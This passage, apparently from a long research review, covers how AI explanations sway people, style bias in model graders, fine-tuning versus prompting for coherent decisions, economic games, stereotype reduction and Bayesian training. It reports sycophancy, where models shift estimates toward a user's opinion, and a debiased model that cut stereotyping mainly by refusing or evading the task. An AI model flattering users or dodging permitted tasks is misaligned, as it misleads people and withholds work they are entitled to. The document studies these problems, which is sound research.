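Explanations can also lead people to abandon their own correct answers. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where an AI system's suggestion differed from a person's first choice. When the suggestion was wrong and came with a written explanation, people with no previous AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. The experienced group switched more often, 59.0% of the time, when the explanation was a bar chart.

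In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested several kinds of explanation on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates who could follow the subject but would struggle to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. The table shows how often people accepted the answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the study's published accuracy rates.

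| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The table only partly supports Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and one-sided explanations are persuasive without being informative. Full reasoning made people much more likely to accept right answers and barely more likely to accept wrong ones, so the share of correct judgments rose from 54% to 60%. Arguments for and against the answer also raised it to 60%, but partly by making people reject more of the wrong answers.

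Each group had only 25 people, so differences of a few points in the table could easily be due to chance. If the pattern is real, the better type of explanation depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Someone checking drug doses should prefer arguments on both sides, because accepting a wrong answer could be much worse than rejecting a right one.

The summary is closest to what most users see, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. In this study, summaries were not much better than no explanation.

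An explanation helps readers if it leads them to accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones, without a larger loss on the other count. Greater trust and high ratings for convincingness don't show that it helped. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced their reliance on wrong ones. Asking a model for sources that readers can open may therefore be more useful than asking for a longer explanation.

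### Model graders can prefer style to correctness

Checking thousands of written answers by hand is expensive, so researchers often have another language model grade them. If the grader gives higher marks to a certain style, a prompt can raise scores by eliciting that style.

Researchers can test whether a grader rewards presentation by pairing a correct answer with a wrong one that looks more impressive. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) includes such pairs. In one, the question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is a plain statement that nothing in particular happens, while the incorrect one cites a 2021 paper to claim that the phone dies. In another, the incorrect answer calls it "an indisputable fact" that hair and nails grow after death. In a third, the correct calculation is in plain text and the wrong one is professionally formatted. If a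 grader chooses the wrong answers in these pairs, but not when both answers have the same style, it is rewarding presentation.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared five model graders from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The graders' style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of text with headings, bullet points and similar formatting over plain prose. The order of the answers had an effect of at most 0.04. Researchers who swap the order of two answers to get a fair verdict may therefore miss a much larger bias.

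Using human graders only partly solves the problem. Earlier studies summarized in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that model graders favour long answers more than people do, but that fake references and rich formatting influence both.

A grader with this weakness can still look accurate, because better answers are often more detailed. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that grade answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was worse in 32% of pairs, and the graders were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was worse in half the pairs, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A grader that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would score 68% on the original data and 50% on the balanced data,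 close to these graders' results.

The same study measures a grader's preference for length by comparing its accuracy on two sets of pairs:

$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy when the longer answer is better} - \text{accuracy when the shorter answer is better}$$

A grader that picks the better answer 85% of the time when that answer is longer, but only 55% of the time when it is shorter, has a length bias of 30 percentage points. If a step-by-step prompt doubles the length of a model's answers, this grader will tend to prefer the longer answers even when the reasoning is no better.

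A higher grade is better evidence of improved reasoning if it persists when the compared answers have the same length and format. Where the correct answers are known, researchers can also check the model's answers against them, as Hu and colleagues did for prompts that assign expert roles.

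## Does fine-tuning on worked decisions do better than prompting the same model?

Fine-tuning on worked decisions helped most when models had to answer immediately or were too small to follow written instructions well. It added much less for stronger models that could write out their reasoning, and sometimes made them worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. For reducing social stereotypes, a prompt worked better than training. Prompting and supervised fine-tuning can be compared directly on the same model when the prompt states how bad each mistake would be. A program can then check whether the model's choice follows from its own estimate, and the style of the explanation can't affect the score.

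### Testing a model against its own estimate

Yamin and colleagues built their test from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and spam. They turned ten records from each dataset into short descriptions. One is of a 27-year-old student who passed none of four courses in the first semester and none of five in the second.

The model first sees only the description and estimates the probability that the student will drop out. The researchers ask five times and average the answers. In a new conversation, the model sees the same description with a decision and must state a probability and choose an option. With losses of 100 for needless support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, the threshold for offering support is again 9.1%.

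Suppose the model's average estimate of the risk is 80%. Once the costs appear, it estimates 60% and recommends doing nothing. The estimate has fallen by 20 percentage points, although the costs give no new information about the student. The recommendation also contradicts the new estimate, because 60% is still far above the threshold.

The study measures these two mistakes separately. For decision $i$, let $p_i$ be the model's average estimate before it sees the costs, $p'_i$ the probability it states with its decision, and $d_i$ the option it chooses. Let $d^*(p'_i)$ be the option with the lower expected cost at that stated probability. Over $N$ decisions:

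$$\text{belief distortion error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|p'_i - p_i\right|$$

$$\text{belief-conditional decision error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[d_i \neq d^*(p'_i)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the model's choice differs from the better option and 0 otherwise. A model can have a large error on one measure and none on the other. If the estimate in the example had fallen from 80% to 5%, doing nothing would have been the coherent choice. The belief distortion would be 75 points, but there would be no decision error.

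Each case came with five pairs of costs, ranging from a false positive ten times as costly as a false negative to the reverse. The researchers also wrote every decision in eight framings, which fall into four types.

| Type | Framings | Example with a threshold of 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Intervention, insurance | Pay 100 to avoid a loss of 1,100 if the event happens |
| Bet | Betting, trading | Risk 100 to make a profit of 1,000 if the event happens |
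| Certain or conditional payment | Contingency fee, holding out for a higher price | Take 100 for certain, or get 1,100 only if the event happens |
| Ratio | Relative losses, relative rewards | Missing the event costs ten times as much as acting needlessly |

The prompts never state the threshold, so the model has to work out from each description how the payoffs compare.

### Three prompts and two kinds of training

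The six models were Google's Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B) and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (2B, 4B and 9B). They are small enough for an organization to run on its own hardware, which matters when it can't share its data with an outside provider.

One prompt asked for only a probability and a choice. A chain-of-thought prompt told the model to estimate the probability, calculate the expected value of each option and choose the better one. The third prompt added two worked examples to these instructions. In one example, an event has a 20% chance of happening, and the model can either pay 50 or risk losing 300 if it happens. The expected loss of the risk is 60, so paying 50 is better.

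These last two prompts are a much stronger baseline than an instruction to be rational, because they spell out the correct method. However, the researchers switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode to score only the reasoning they had asked for. The results therefore don't show how well those models would do with that mode on.

Yamin and colleagues made the fine-tuning answers from each model's own estimates. The target probability was the model's average estimate for the case, and the target choice was the option with the lower expected cost at that probability. One version of each model was trained on short answers containing only the probability and the choice. Another was trained on reasoned answers, which began with the model's own earlier reasoning about the case and ended with a correct calculation written by a program.

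The datasets record whether each student dropped out, but the researchers didn't use these outcomes as training answers. They wanted the training to teach a model to keep its estimate and act on it, whether or not the estimate was right.

To test whether the models had learned a general rule, the researchers left five subjects out of training, including wildfires and heart disease. Each training run also left out two of the eight framings. In half of the runs, the two were of the same type, such as betting and trading. In the other half, they were of different types, so the model still trained on the other framing of each type.

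### Written reasoning brought most of the gain for stronger models

When the original models had to answer immediately, they contradicted their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of their decisions. The larger models were barely better than the smaller ones. Fine-tuning on short answers reduced this error for every model in every test. It worked almost as well on new subjects as on familiar ones. The difference was at most 3 percentage points for five of the six models, and the sixth did better on new subjects.

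Models did worse on new framings. A model that had never trained on a type of payoff still contradicted itself in 16% to 43% of decisions. Models did better when their training had included the other framing of the same type.

Asking a model to answer immediately is a weak baseline because it prevents the model from writing out a calculation. With the chain-of-thought prompt, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 4B and 9B contradicted themselves in only 5% to 8% of decisions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on reasoned answers reduced this to less than 2% on familiar framings. Most of the improvement over an immediate answer therefore came from letting these models write out the calculation, which requires no training.

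The other three models did much worse with the same instructions. Even with the chain-of-thought prompt or worked examples, they contradicted themselves in 15% to 50% of decisions. Fine-tuning on reasoned answers reduced that rate several-fold. Training seems most useful for models too weak to carry out a method described in a prompt.

When tested on types of payoff that were not in their training data, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3.5 9B contradicted themselves more often after fine-tuning on reasoned answers than the original models did with the chain-of-thought prompt. This is probably because the training answers included a ready-made calculation for each familiar framing. A model could learn to fill in these calculations without learning how to set one up from a new description.

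A bank that always presents loan decisions in the same way could benefit from fine-tuning, because it lowers error on familiar framings. Someone who wants advice on many kinds of decisions might do better with the original model and a good prompt, at least if the model is one of the stronger ones.

### The stakes changed the estimates

The models' probability estimates also changed when the costs appeared. Beyond random variation, the original models' estimates shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points when they answered immediately, and by 10 to 27 points when they reasoned in writing or saw worked examples. Writing out the calculation often corrected the choice but did not keep the estimate stable.

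Fine-tuning on short answers reduced the shift to between 2 and 12 points. New framings added at most 2 points, but new subjects doubled or tripled the shift. Choices showed the opposite pattern, worsening more with new framings than with new subjects. The rule for comparing costs is the same in medicine and finance, so a model that learns it in one can apply it in the other. But the model's estimates depend on the subject, and it was trained to keep them steady only on the subjects in its training data.

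Training on reasoned answers was less dependable here. For Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, the chain-of-thought prompt alone kept estimates about as steady as training did. Short answers worked better for the Qwen models, while reasoned answers tended to work better for Gemma.

This training can make a model's estimates steadier without making them more accurate. If the original estimate is wrong, the model learns to keep it, so it could score perfectly on both measures and still give bad advice.

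### When a cost is missing

A coherent decision-maker should also notice when it lacks the information to decide. Yamin and colleagues removed one or both costs from half of the problems and replaced each with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In the dropout problem, for instance, they replaced the cost of needless support with a statement that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. Time is a kind of cost, but the prompt gives no way to compare it with the loss of 1,000 from a missed dropout. The right response is to estimate the risk, say which cost is missing and make no recommendation.

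When asked for an immediate answer, the original models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of problems. About half the problems were complete, so always answering that nothing was missing would have been right about half the time. The models must therefore have made mistakes on complete problems as well as overlooking gaps in others. Written reasoning and worked examples helped the larger models, but no score exceeded 87%.

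Fine-tuning on short answers raised the score to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and to at least 93% for the others. Gemma 4 12B reached 99.7%. Training on reasoned answers never produced a higher score on this task than training on short answers, and it often produced a lower one.

The models became better at spotting missing costs than at using the costs they were given. On complete problems, the models trained on short answers for this task contradicted their own estimates in 12% to 27% of decisions. All but the two smallest did so more often than their original versions did with a chain-of-thought prompt.

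The researchers therefore divided the work between two fine-tuned models. A model trained on short answers checked whether the problem included both costs. If it did, a second model, trained on reasoned answers to complete problems only, made the choice. For five of the six models, this system correctly handled 88% to 99% of cases, identifying any missing costs and choosing coherently when none were missing. Without fine-tuning, the larger models reached about 70% with their best prompts, and no model exceeded 30% when answering immediately.

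The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the prompted models had to diagnose the problem and solve it in a single response. Yamin and colleagues did not test an original model with a separate prompt for each step. The larger models already made coherent choices in most complete problems when they reasoned in writing, so separate prompts might have achieved part of the gain from fine-tuning.

### Training GPT-4o to play for itself

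*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) compared a role prompt with fine-tuning in economic games, using GPT-4o, now an old model. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, one player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the other sees this choice before making their own. With one set of payoffs, each player gets 45 points if both cooperate and 15 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 10 points and the other gets 90.

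A second player who wants as many points as possible should always defect, because 90 is more than 45 and 15 is more than 10. The second player's choice is a clean test because the answer doesn't depend on estimating what the other person will do.

Cooperating can be rational for someone who cares about the other player, but the standard instructions were for GPT-4o to make the decisions it thought would maximize its own points. It still cooperated 98% of the time after the first player had cooperated. People in an earlier experiment did so 31% of the time.

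The role prompt told the model to act as "a purely self-interested participant" and earn as many points as possible for itself. Lu and colleagues also tested it in two other games. In the trust game, the first player can invest money, which grows, and the second decides whether to return some of it or keep it all. In the ultimatum game, the first player proposes how to split 100 points. If the second player rejects an unequal split, both get 10.

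The table shows how often the models made each choice as the second player, averaged over six sets of payoffs. Its last column gives results for two OpenAI reasoning models that received the standard instructions and no extra training.

| Choice | Best for a self-interested player | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with role prompt | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | o3-mini and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate after cooperation | Never | 98% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
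| Cooperate after defection | Never | 2% | 34% | 0% | 0% |
| Return money in the trust game | Never | 95% | 97% | 55% | 0% |
| Accept an unequal split | Always | 92% | 95% | 56% | 100% |

The role prompt reduced GPT-4o's cooperation as the first player from 97% of games to 66%. But as the second player, GPT-4o began to cooperate with people who had just defected. With the payoffs above, this means giving up 5 points to give the other player 75 more, which is odd for a purely self-interested participant.

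The answer format may have been part of the problem, because its 20-character limit left no room for reasoning. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a more detailed prompt might have worked. They chose not to test one because they wanted the model to have a stable goal of its own, without a new set of rules for each situation. They therefore compared a few sentences about self-interest with training on hundreds of solved problems.

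### What 400 solved games taught the model

The fine-tuning data consisted of 400 prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, each with a worked solution. In one example, both players get 81 points for cooperating and 38 for defecting, while a lone cooperator gets 34 and a lone defector 90. The solution first notes that the second player should defect in either case. It then works out the first player's best move, assuming that 28% of people cooperate after cooperation and 11% after defection:

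$$\text{cooperate: } 0.28 \times 81 + 0.72 \times 34 = 47.16$$

$$\text{defect: } 0.11 \times 90 + 0.89 \times 38 = 43.72$$

The first player should cooperate here, for purely selfish reasons.

After this training, GPT-4o never cooperated as the second player in the prisoner's dilemma. It could have learned to defect without learning to compare payoffs, because defecting second is the best choice in every prisoner's dilemma and all 400 solutions gave that answer.

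The model's choices as the first player suggest that it had learned an answer in this way. It cooperated every time, with nearly the same certainty across all six sets of payoffs, including the one that gave 45 points for mutual cooperation. In that game, it estimated that about 50% of people would cooperate if the first player cooperated, and 47% if the first player defected. With those estimates, cooperating would earn 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50. Defecting would also have earned more with the figures in the training examples, 28% and 11%.

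Lu and colleagues suspect that their choice of examples caused this error. To distinguish a selfish player from an altruistic one or one who dislikes inequality, they had included many games in which a selfish player should cooperate first.

The training carried over only partly to the other games. In the trust game, the fine-tuned model still returned money 55% of the time. A variant trained without cues about the player's identity returned it only 9% of the time, so the result depended on details of the training data.

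In the ultimatum game, fine-tuning made the model less self-interested. The fine-tuned model always accepted a split of 60 to 40 but never accepted 85 to 15, even though accepting would have given it 15 points and rejecting gave it 10. The original model accepted the 85-to-15 split 54% of the time without the role prompt and 74% with it, so the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on this choice.

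The two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, came very close to the self-interested answer in all four rows of the table. They had learned to reason through many kinds of problems, mainly in science, mathematics and programming, and needed no examples from these games. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because they are different models from GPT-4o. But it suggests that a few hundred solutions to one game are a poor substitute for a more general ability to work out the payoffs.

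### From games to prices

Lu and colleagues then tested the fine-tuned model in a simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, two copies of a model set prices for competing products, given the prices and profits from earlier rounds. If each seller maximized its own profit in a single round, both would charge 1.473. A monopolist controlling both products would charge 1.925.

One prompt encouraged the sellers to explore and pointed out that undercutting a rival increases sales. Another emphasized long-run profit. The table also includes a "moral" version of GPT-4o, trained on the same type of game but with a different goal. This version gave equal weight to its own expected payoff and the payoff it would get if the other player acted the same way.

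| Model | Average price with the undercutting prompt | Average price with the long-run profit prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.528 | 1.838 |
| Fine-tuned for self-interest | 1.475 | 1.726 |
| Fine-tuned for the moral goal | 1.436 | 1.639 |

With the undercutting prompt, the self-interested model's average price was almost exactly the competitive price. This is the best evidence in the study that the training carried over, but the prices were spread widely above and below that level, and each prompt had only three runs.

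The prompt affected prices more than the training did. Training for self-interest lowered the average price by 0.05 with one prompt and 0.11 with the other, while changing the prompt moved the price by 0.25 even after training. The higher prices can still be consistent with self-interest, because over many rounds two sellers can both earn more if neither undercuts the other.

The moral model's prices are harder to reconcile with its training. If both sellers charge the same price, each earns the most at the monopoly price. A seller that gives weight to what would happen if its rival copied it should therefore charge more than a purely self-interested seller. The moral model charged less with both prompts. Lu and colleagues see its low prices as consistent with its moral goal, but the formula they trained it on implies higher prices. Training changed the model's behaviour in a new setting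 without clearly transferring the goal behind the examples.

The pricing test didn't include GPT-4o with the self-interest role prompt, so it can't show whether fine-tuning would have beaten that prompt here.

### Where revision beat training

Raj and colleagues found a clearer advantage for prompting when they tried to reduce social stereotyping. They adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining someone who contradicts a stereotype or taking that person's point of view. They turned each technique into three steps, which they gave to models through instructions and examples in the prompt, fine-tuning, or guided revision of the model's first answer.

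In one test question, a board meeting starts late because a man and a woman were delayed, and the model has to say which was the secretary. The right answer is that there is not enough information. In guided revision, the model answers, then receives its own answer with a new prompt. One version of this prompt asks it to identify any stereotype, imagine a person who contradicts it, describe that person in more detail, and revise the answer to remove any bias.

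The fine-tuning used 500 examples of biased statements followed by three-step corrections, plus 100 general examples. The researchers compared these methods with eleven existing ones on three models and five sets of test questions. Guided revision alone and guided revision with fine-tuning had the two best average ranks on every model. Revision alone came first on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B, while revision with fine-tuning came first on Llama 3.1 8B.

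The table shows the difference on CrowS-Pairs, a test that pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one. Each score is the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence, so an unbiased model would score 50%.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuning alone | Revision alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 64.2% | 45.8% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.1% | 67.0% | 48.2% | 47.3% |
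| Qwen3.5 27B | 63.5% | 63.3% | 47.7% | 45.3% |

Fine-tuning alone barely changed these scores. Putting a worked example in the prompt changed them too much. The models then preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% to 25% of pairs, which is further from 50% than before.

Revision worked here, even though asking a model to review its reasoning often doesn't help, probably because the revision prompt specifies exactly what kind of error to look for and a stereotype is often visible in the question or the answer. Stav and colleagues likewise found that second attempts helped most when answers were easy to check. However, revision doubled the time per answer, because the model has to respond twice.

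The weak result for fine-tuning may be partly due to a mismatch between training and testing. The training examples showed how to correct an openly biased statement, while the tests involved answering a question or comparing two sentences. Yamin and colleagues trained their models on the same kinds of decisions they tested, but those models still had trouble when the payoffs took an unfamiliar form.

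Revision's advantage also shrank outside the main tests. When Llama 3.1 8B continued sentences about people from different groups, revision lowered the share of negative continuations only from 10.7% to 10.3%, which could easily be chance. On another set of 50 prompts, GPT-5.5 rated how harmful the model's continuations were, from 0 to 6. The average fell from 0.96 to 0.76 with either revision or fine-tuning alone. It fell to 0.10 with both, but the model reduced its stereotyping largely by avoiding the task. Its average score for refusal and evasion rose from 0.10 to 1.94 on a scale from 0 to 2.

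## Can a model be trained to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule?

Yamin and colleagues trained models to keep a probability estimate steady when the stated costs change, because costs are not evidence. New evidence should change the estimate by the amount Bayes' rule gives. On narrow tasks, training has made small models much better at updating this way, while prompting alone hardly helped. The most effective training examples came from a program that follows Bayes' rule exactly, although many of its answers were wrong.

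### Guessing what a traveller wants

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models recommend flights to simulated travellers. Each traveller gives departure time, duration, number of stops and price a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. Excluding the case where all four weights are zero, there are 624 possible sets of weights.

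The researchers never give the model the weights. In each of five rounds, they show it three flights, it recommends one, and they then tell it which one the traveller chose. After each round, they test it on 100 new sets of three flights without telling it the answers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

Suppose a traveller picks a $750 non-stop flight of about four hours over a $100 flight that takes ten hours and stops twice. If the departure times are the same, this traveller can't care only about saving money, but might want a short flight, few stops or even a high price. In the next round, the traveller picks a $370 flight over one that costs $290 and takes 15 minutes longer. Both have one stop, so a dislike of stops alone can't explain this choice.

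The ideal Bayesian assistant, an ordinary computer program, works the same way. It starts by treating all 624 sets of weights as equally likely and crosses out those that would have led to a different choice. It then averages the remaining sets and recommends the flight that scores best under the average. It is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. It can't reach 100% because five choices still leave several kinds of traveller possible.

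Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, was right 37% of the time after one round and still 37% after five. Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight models tested, improved from 45% to 58%. People who took the assistant's role improved from 39% to 47%.

### Prompts left the model where it was

Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to help Gemma without training it. Chain-of-thought prompting brought it to 39%. Showing it only correct past recommendations, much like few-shot examples, gave 36%. Using thirty rounds instead of five gave 37%.

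Gemma still scored only 38% when the prompt included the Bayesian assistant's conclusions about the traveller's preferences, so it had trouble using correct beliefs as well as forming them.

Combining prompting with software worked better. Accuracy rose to 48% when the researchers asked Gemma to rate the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5 and had a program choose the flight from those ratings. As in Sprague and colleagues' experiments, having software do the calculation helped more than asking the model to reason in writing. The same method added 6 to 9 points for Llama 3 8B, GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but did not help Qwen 2.5 7B. Qiu and colleagues report the other attempts only for Gemma and acknowledge that different prompts might work better.

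### Why wrong guesses teach better than right answers

The researchers then fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 five-round conversations. Training took about an hour per model on four graphics processors. In one version of the conversations, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller would choose. In the other, it made the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong, especially in early rounds.

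Training on correct answers raised Gemma's accuracy after five rounds from 37% to 61%. Training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses instead raised it to 76%, close to the assistant's own 81%.

The correct answers depend on preferences that the conversation has not yet revealed. A traveller who picks the $750 flight, for example, may hate stops or may like high prices, and the next correct answer may depend on which is true. The text is the same in both cases, but the model has to learn two different answers. The Bayesian assistant's guess depends on the choices so far, so the model can learn a rule that connects those choices to the guess.

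Averaged over enough examples, the correct answers should teach a model much the same thing. But Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they tried more examples, so this explanation may be incomplete.

Errors alone do not explain the improvement. Gemma reached only 45% when it was trained on correct answers with 40% of them replaced by random wrong ones. The Bayesian assistant's starting beliefs mattered less. Gemma still reached 66% after learning from an assistant that began with the opposite of Gemma's own assumptions about travellers.

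### Hotels, shopping and real travellers

Qiu and colleagues tested the models on two tasks that were not in the training data. In one, the models recommended hotels described by price, rating, amenities and distance from the centre. In the other, they recommended real products, such as shirts, from long descriptions. The table gives accuracy after five rounds.

| Task and model | Original | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
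|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels, Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping, Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping, Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping, Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

The shopping result is more impressive because nobody can easily list every preference a shopper might have and apply Bayes' rule to the list. Training directly on shopping conversations worked even better, at 81% to 84%.

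*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a Google Research article by two of the researchers, describes the new skills as not specific to one task. But in all three tasks, a model watches someone choose and predicts the next choice, so the results don't show that it would handle a medical test or a news report any better.

The researchers also collected choices from 500 real people. The original models did well on these from the start, because most people want cheap flights, but only the trained models improved as they saw more choices.

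The trained models also outperformed the exact Bayesian assistant, because people's choices matched their stated preferences only about 60% of the time. The assistant assumes that travellers never make mistakes, so one careless choice can make it permanently rule out a traveller's real preferences. The trained models had learned a less rigid version of its method.

### Does the trained model hold beliefs and use them?

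A model could recommend the same flights as the Bayesian assistant without reasoning in the same way. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested for this by examining the internals of Qiu and colleagues' models, focusing on Gemma. They set four requirements: the model should act like the Bayesian assistant, represent its beliefs, act on those beliefs, and turn them into choices as expected utility requires.

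Gemma trained on Bayesian guesses met the first requirement fairly well. It agreed with the assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for Gemma trained on correct answers. When it disagreed, it usually leaned towards the assistant's second choice.

For the second requirement, the researchers trained probes to read the assistant's probabilities for each preference from the numbers inside the model. They measured the mismatch between the probes' output and the assistant's probabilities by *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Treating every preference as equally likely would give between 0.6 and 0.8. The probes reached 0.25 in the model trained on Bayesian guesses and 0.40 in the one trained on correct answers. They recovered almost no information about these probabilities from the original Gemma.

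A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether inserting a belief changed the model's recommendations. They took 500 conversations in which the assistant was most confident that the traveller liked long flights, for example, and averaged the model's internal numbers across them. They then blended this average into the model during other conversations. The model's recommendation should change when the new belief would change the Bayesian assistant's recommendation, and otherwise stay the same. A model that ignores the inserted belief scores 50% on this test.

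The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77%, and the one trained on correct answers scored 52%. Inserting random numbers of the same size had almost no effect.

Next, the researchers exchanged beliefs between the two models. The score of the model trained on correct answers rose from 52% to 61% when it received beliefs from the model trained on Bayesian guesses. The reverse exchange lowered the Bayesian-trained model's score from 77% to 61%. Better beliefs therefore explain part of the difference, but the model trained on correct answers also makes less use of the beliefs it receives.

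A separate test supports this. A program chose flights using the beliefs that the probes had found in each model. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, the program's choices matched the Bayesian assistant's 86% of the time, barely more than the 84% for the model's own choices. For the model trained on correct answers, the program matched 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model itself, so that model contained useful information that it wasn't using to choose flights.

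Tsvilodub and colleagues consider the last two requirements only partly met. Changing the model's internal numbers at a single point had no effect, so they had to replace the belief across eight layers and 33 positions in the text. They chose these settings to suit the model trained on Bayesian guesses, which may have disadvantaged the other model.

Inserting beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen, even though Bayesian training had raised Qwen's accuracy on flights from 37% to 68%. A model can therefore learn to make better recommendations even when this test gives little evidence that it acts on a stored belief.

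It is also unclear how the model updates its beliefs. Bayes' rule gives the same result whether a reasoner updates after every choice or considers all the choices at the end. When the researchers blocked some of the model's access to earlier text, agreement with the assistant fell to 68% if the model could still access every past choice, but to 56% if it had only a running summary. This suggests that the model uses all the evidence each time, although both restrictions lowered agreement.

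### Learning which questions to ask

In the flight task, the model is given its evidence. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that also chooses which questions to ask. The program asks whichever question it expects to reduce its uncertainty the most. If the answer is a reliable yes or no, the best question is the one with a predicted chance of "yes" closest to 50%.

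They used three tasks. In the first, the model works out three hidden logic circuits by testing them with different inputs. In the second, it asks someone to compare ten pairs of films and then recommends one of 40 others. In the third, it guesses a secret word from a list of 40, using feedback on each letter.

One version of the model learned only the program's questions and decisions. Another also learned to write down the program's beliefs, such as which words were still possible, before each step.

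| Result | Original model, prompted | Trained on actions only | Trained on actions and beliefs | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three circuits solved | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average attempts to guess the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing down beliefs made little difference with the circuits, where each answer directly fills in part of the solution, but a large difference with films and words, where the model has to draw inferences from the answers. The model trained only on actions had learned to ask fairly informative film questions but couldn't use the replies to make a good recommendation.

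The trained model also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest prompted model in the benchmark's published results. It scored 97.4% to Gemini's 39.8% on circuits and 90.0 to 84.3 on a measure of how highly the user would rank the recommended film.

The student's performance depended on its teacher. When Li and colleagues replaced the Bayesian program with Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger language model, the student solved none of the circuit problems. A program that applied Bayes' rule exactly to the circuits produced a weaker student than one that used a close approximation, possibly because the exact program's questions were harder to predict.

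These skills did not transfer. Models that Li and colleagues trained on two of the tasks did no better than the original model on the third. This is a more demanding test than moving from flights to hotels, because the three tasks differ in what is hidden and what the model can ask. Each result comes from a single training run.

### When the evidence is the user's opinion

A model can also update too much. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, and it is hard to measure because a user's opinion can be real evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separated sycophancy from reasonable updating by attributing the same opinion either to a named third person or to the user. If the model knows nothing else about either person, it should change its estimate equally in both versions.

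The researchers asked how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether it was acceptable in a certain country. Some of these questions have no agreed answer, so they tested whether the model's probabilities were coherent. They asked the model for its initial probability that a claim was true, and for how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false. They then applied Bayes' rule to these numbers and compared the result with the model's own updated estimate.

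The researchers measured changes in *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. When a user stated a belief, Llama 3.2 1B's estimates moved by 1.16 on average, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 76%. The same belief had almost no effect when it came from a third person.

The researchers trained this model in two ways. One was supervised fine-tuning on 600 of its own most coherent estimates, with the same target whether or not the prompt contained an opinion. The other trained it on pairs of estimates to prefer the one closer to Bayes' rule. Both methods made its updates more coherent.

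The effect on sycophancy was mixed. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the extra influence of a user's opinion, compared with a third person's, from 1.16 to 0.12. But a third person's opinion then moved the estimate by 0.66, so the model had become easier to sway in general. With five answers sampled per question, this training raised the total effect of a user's opinion from 0.51 to 0.77. Training on pairs lowered the total effect under both methods, to 0.70 and 0.34.

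Atwell and colleagues did not compare these results with those from prompting the model to ignore the user's opinion. The trained model was also small, with 1 billion weights.

### Better beliefs do not guarantee better decisions

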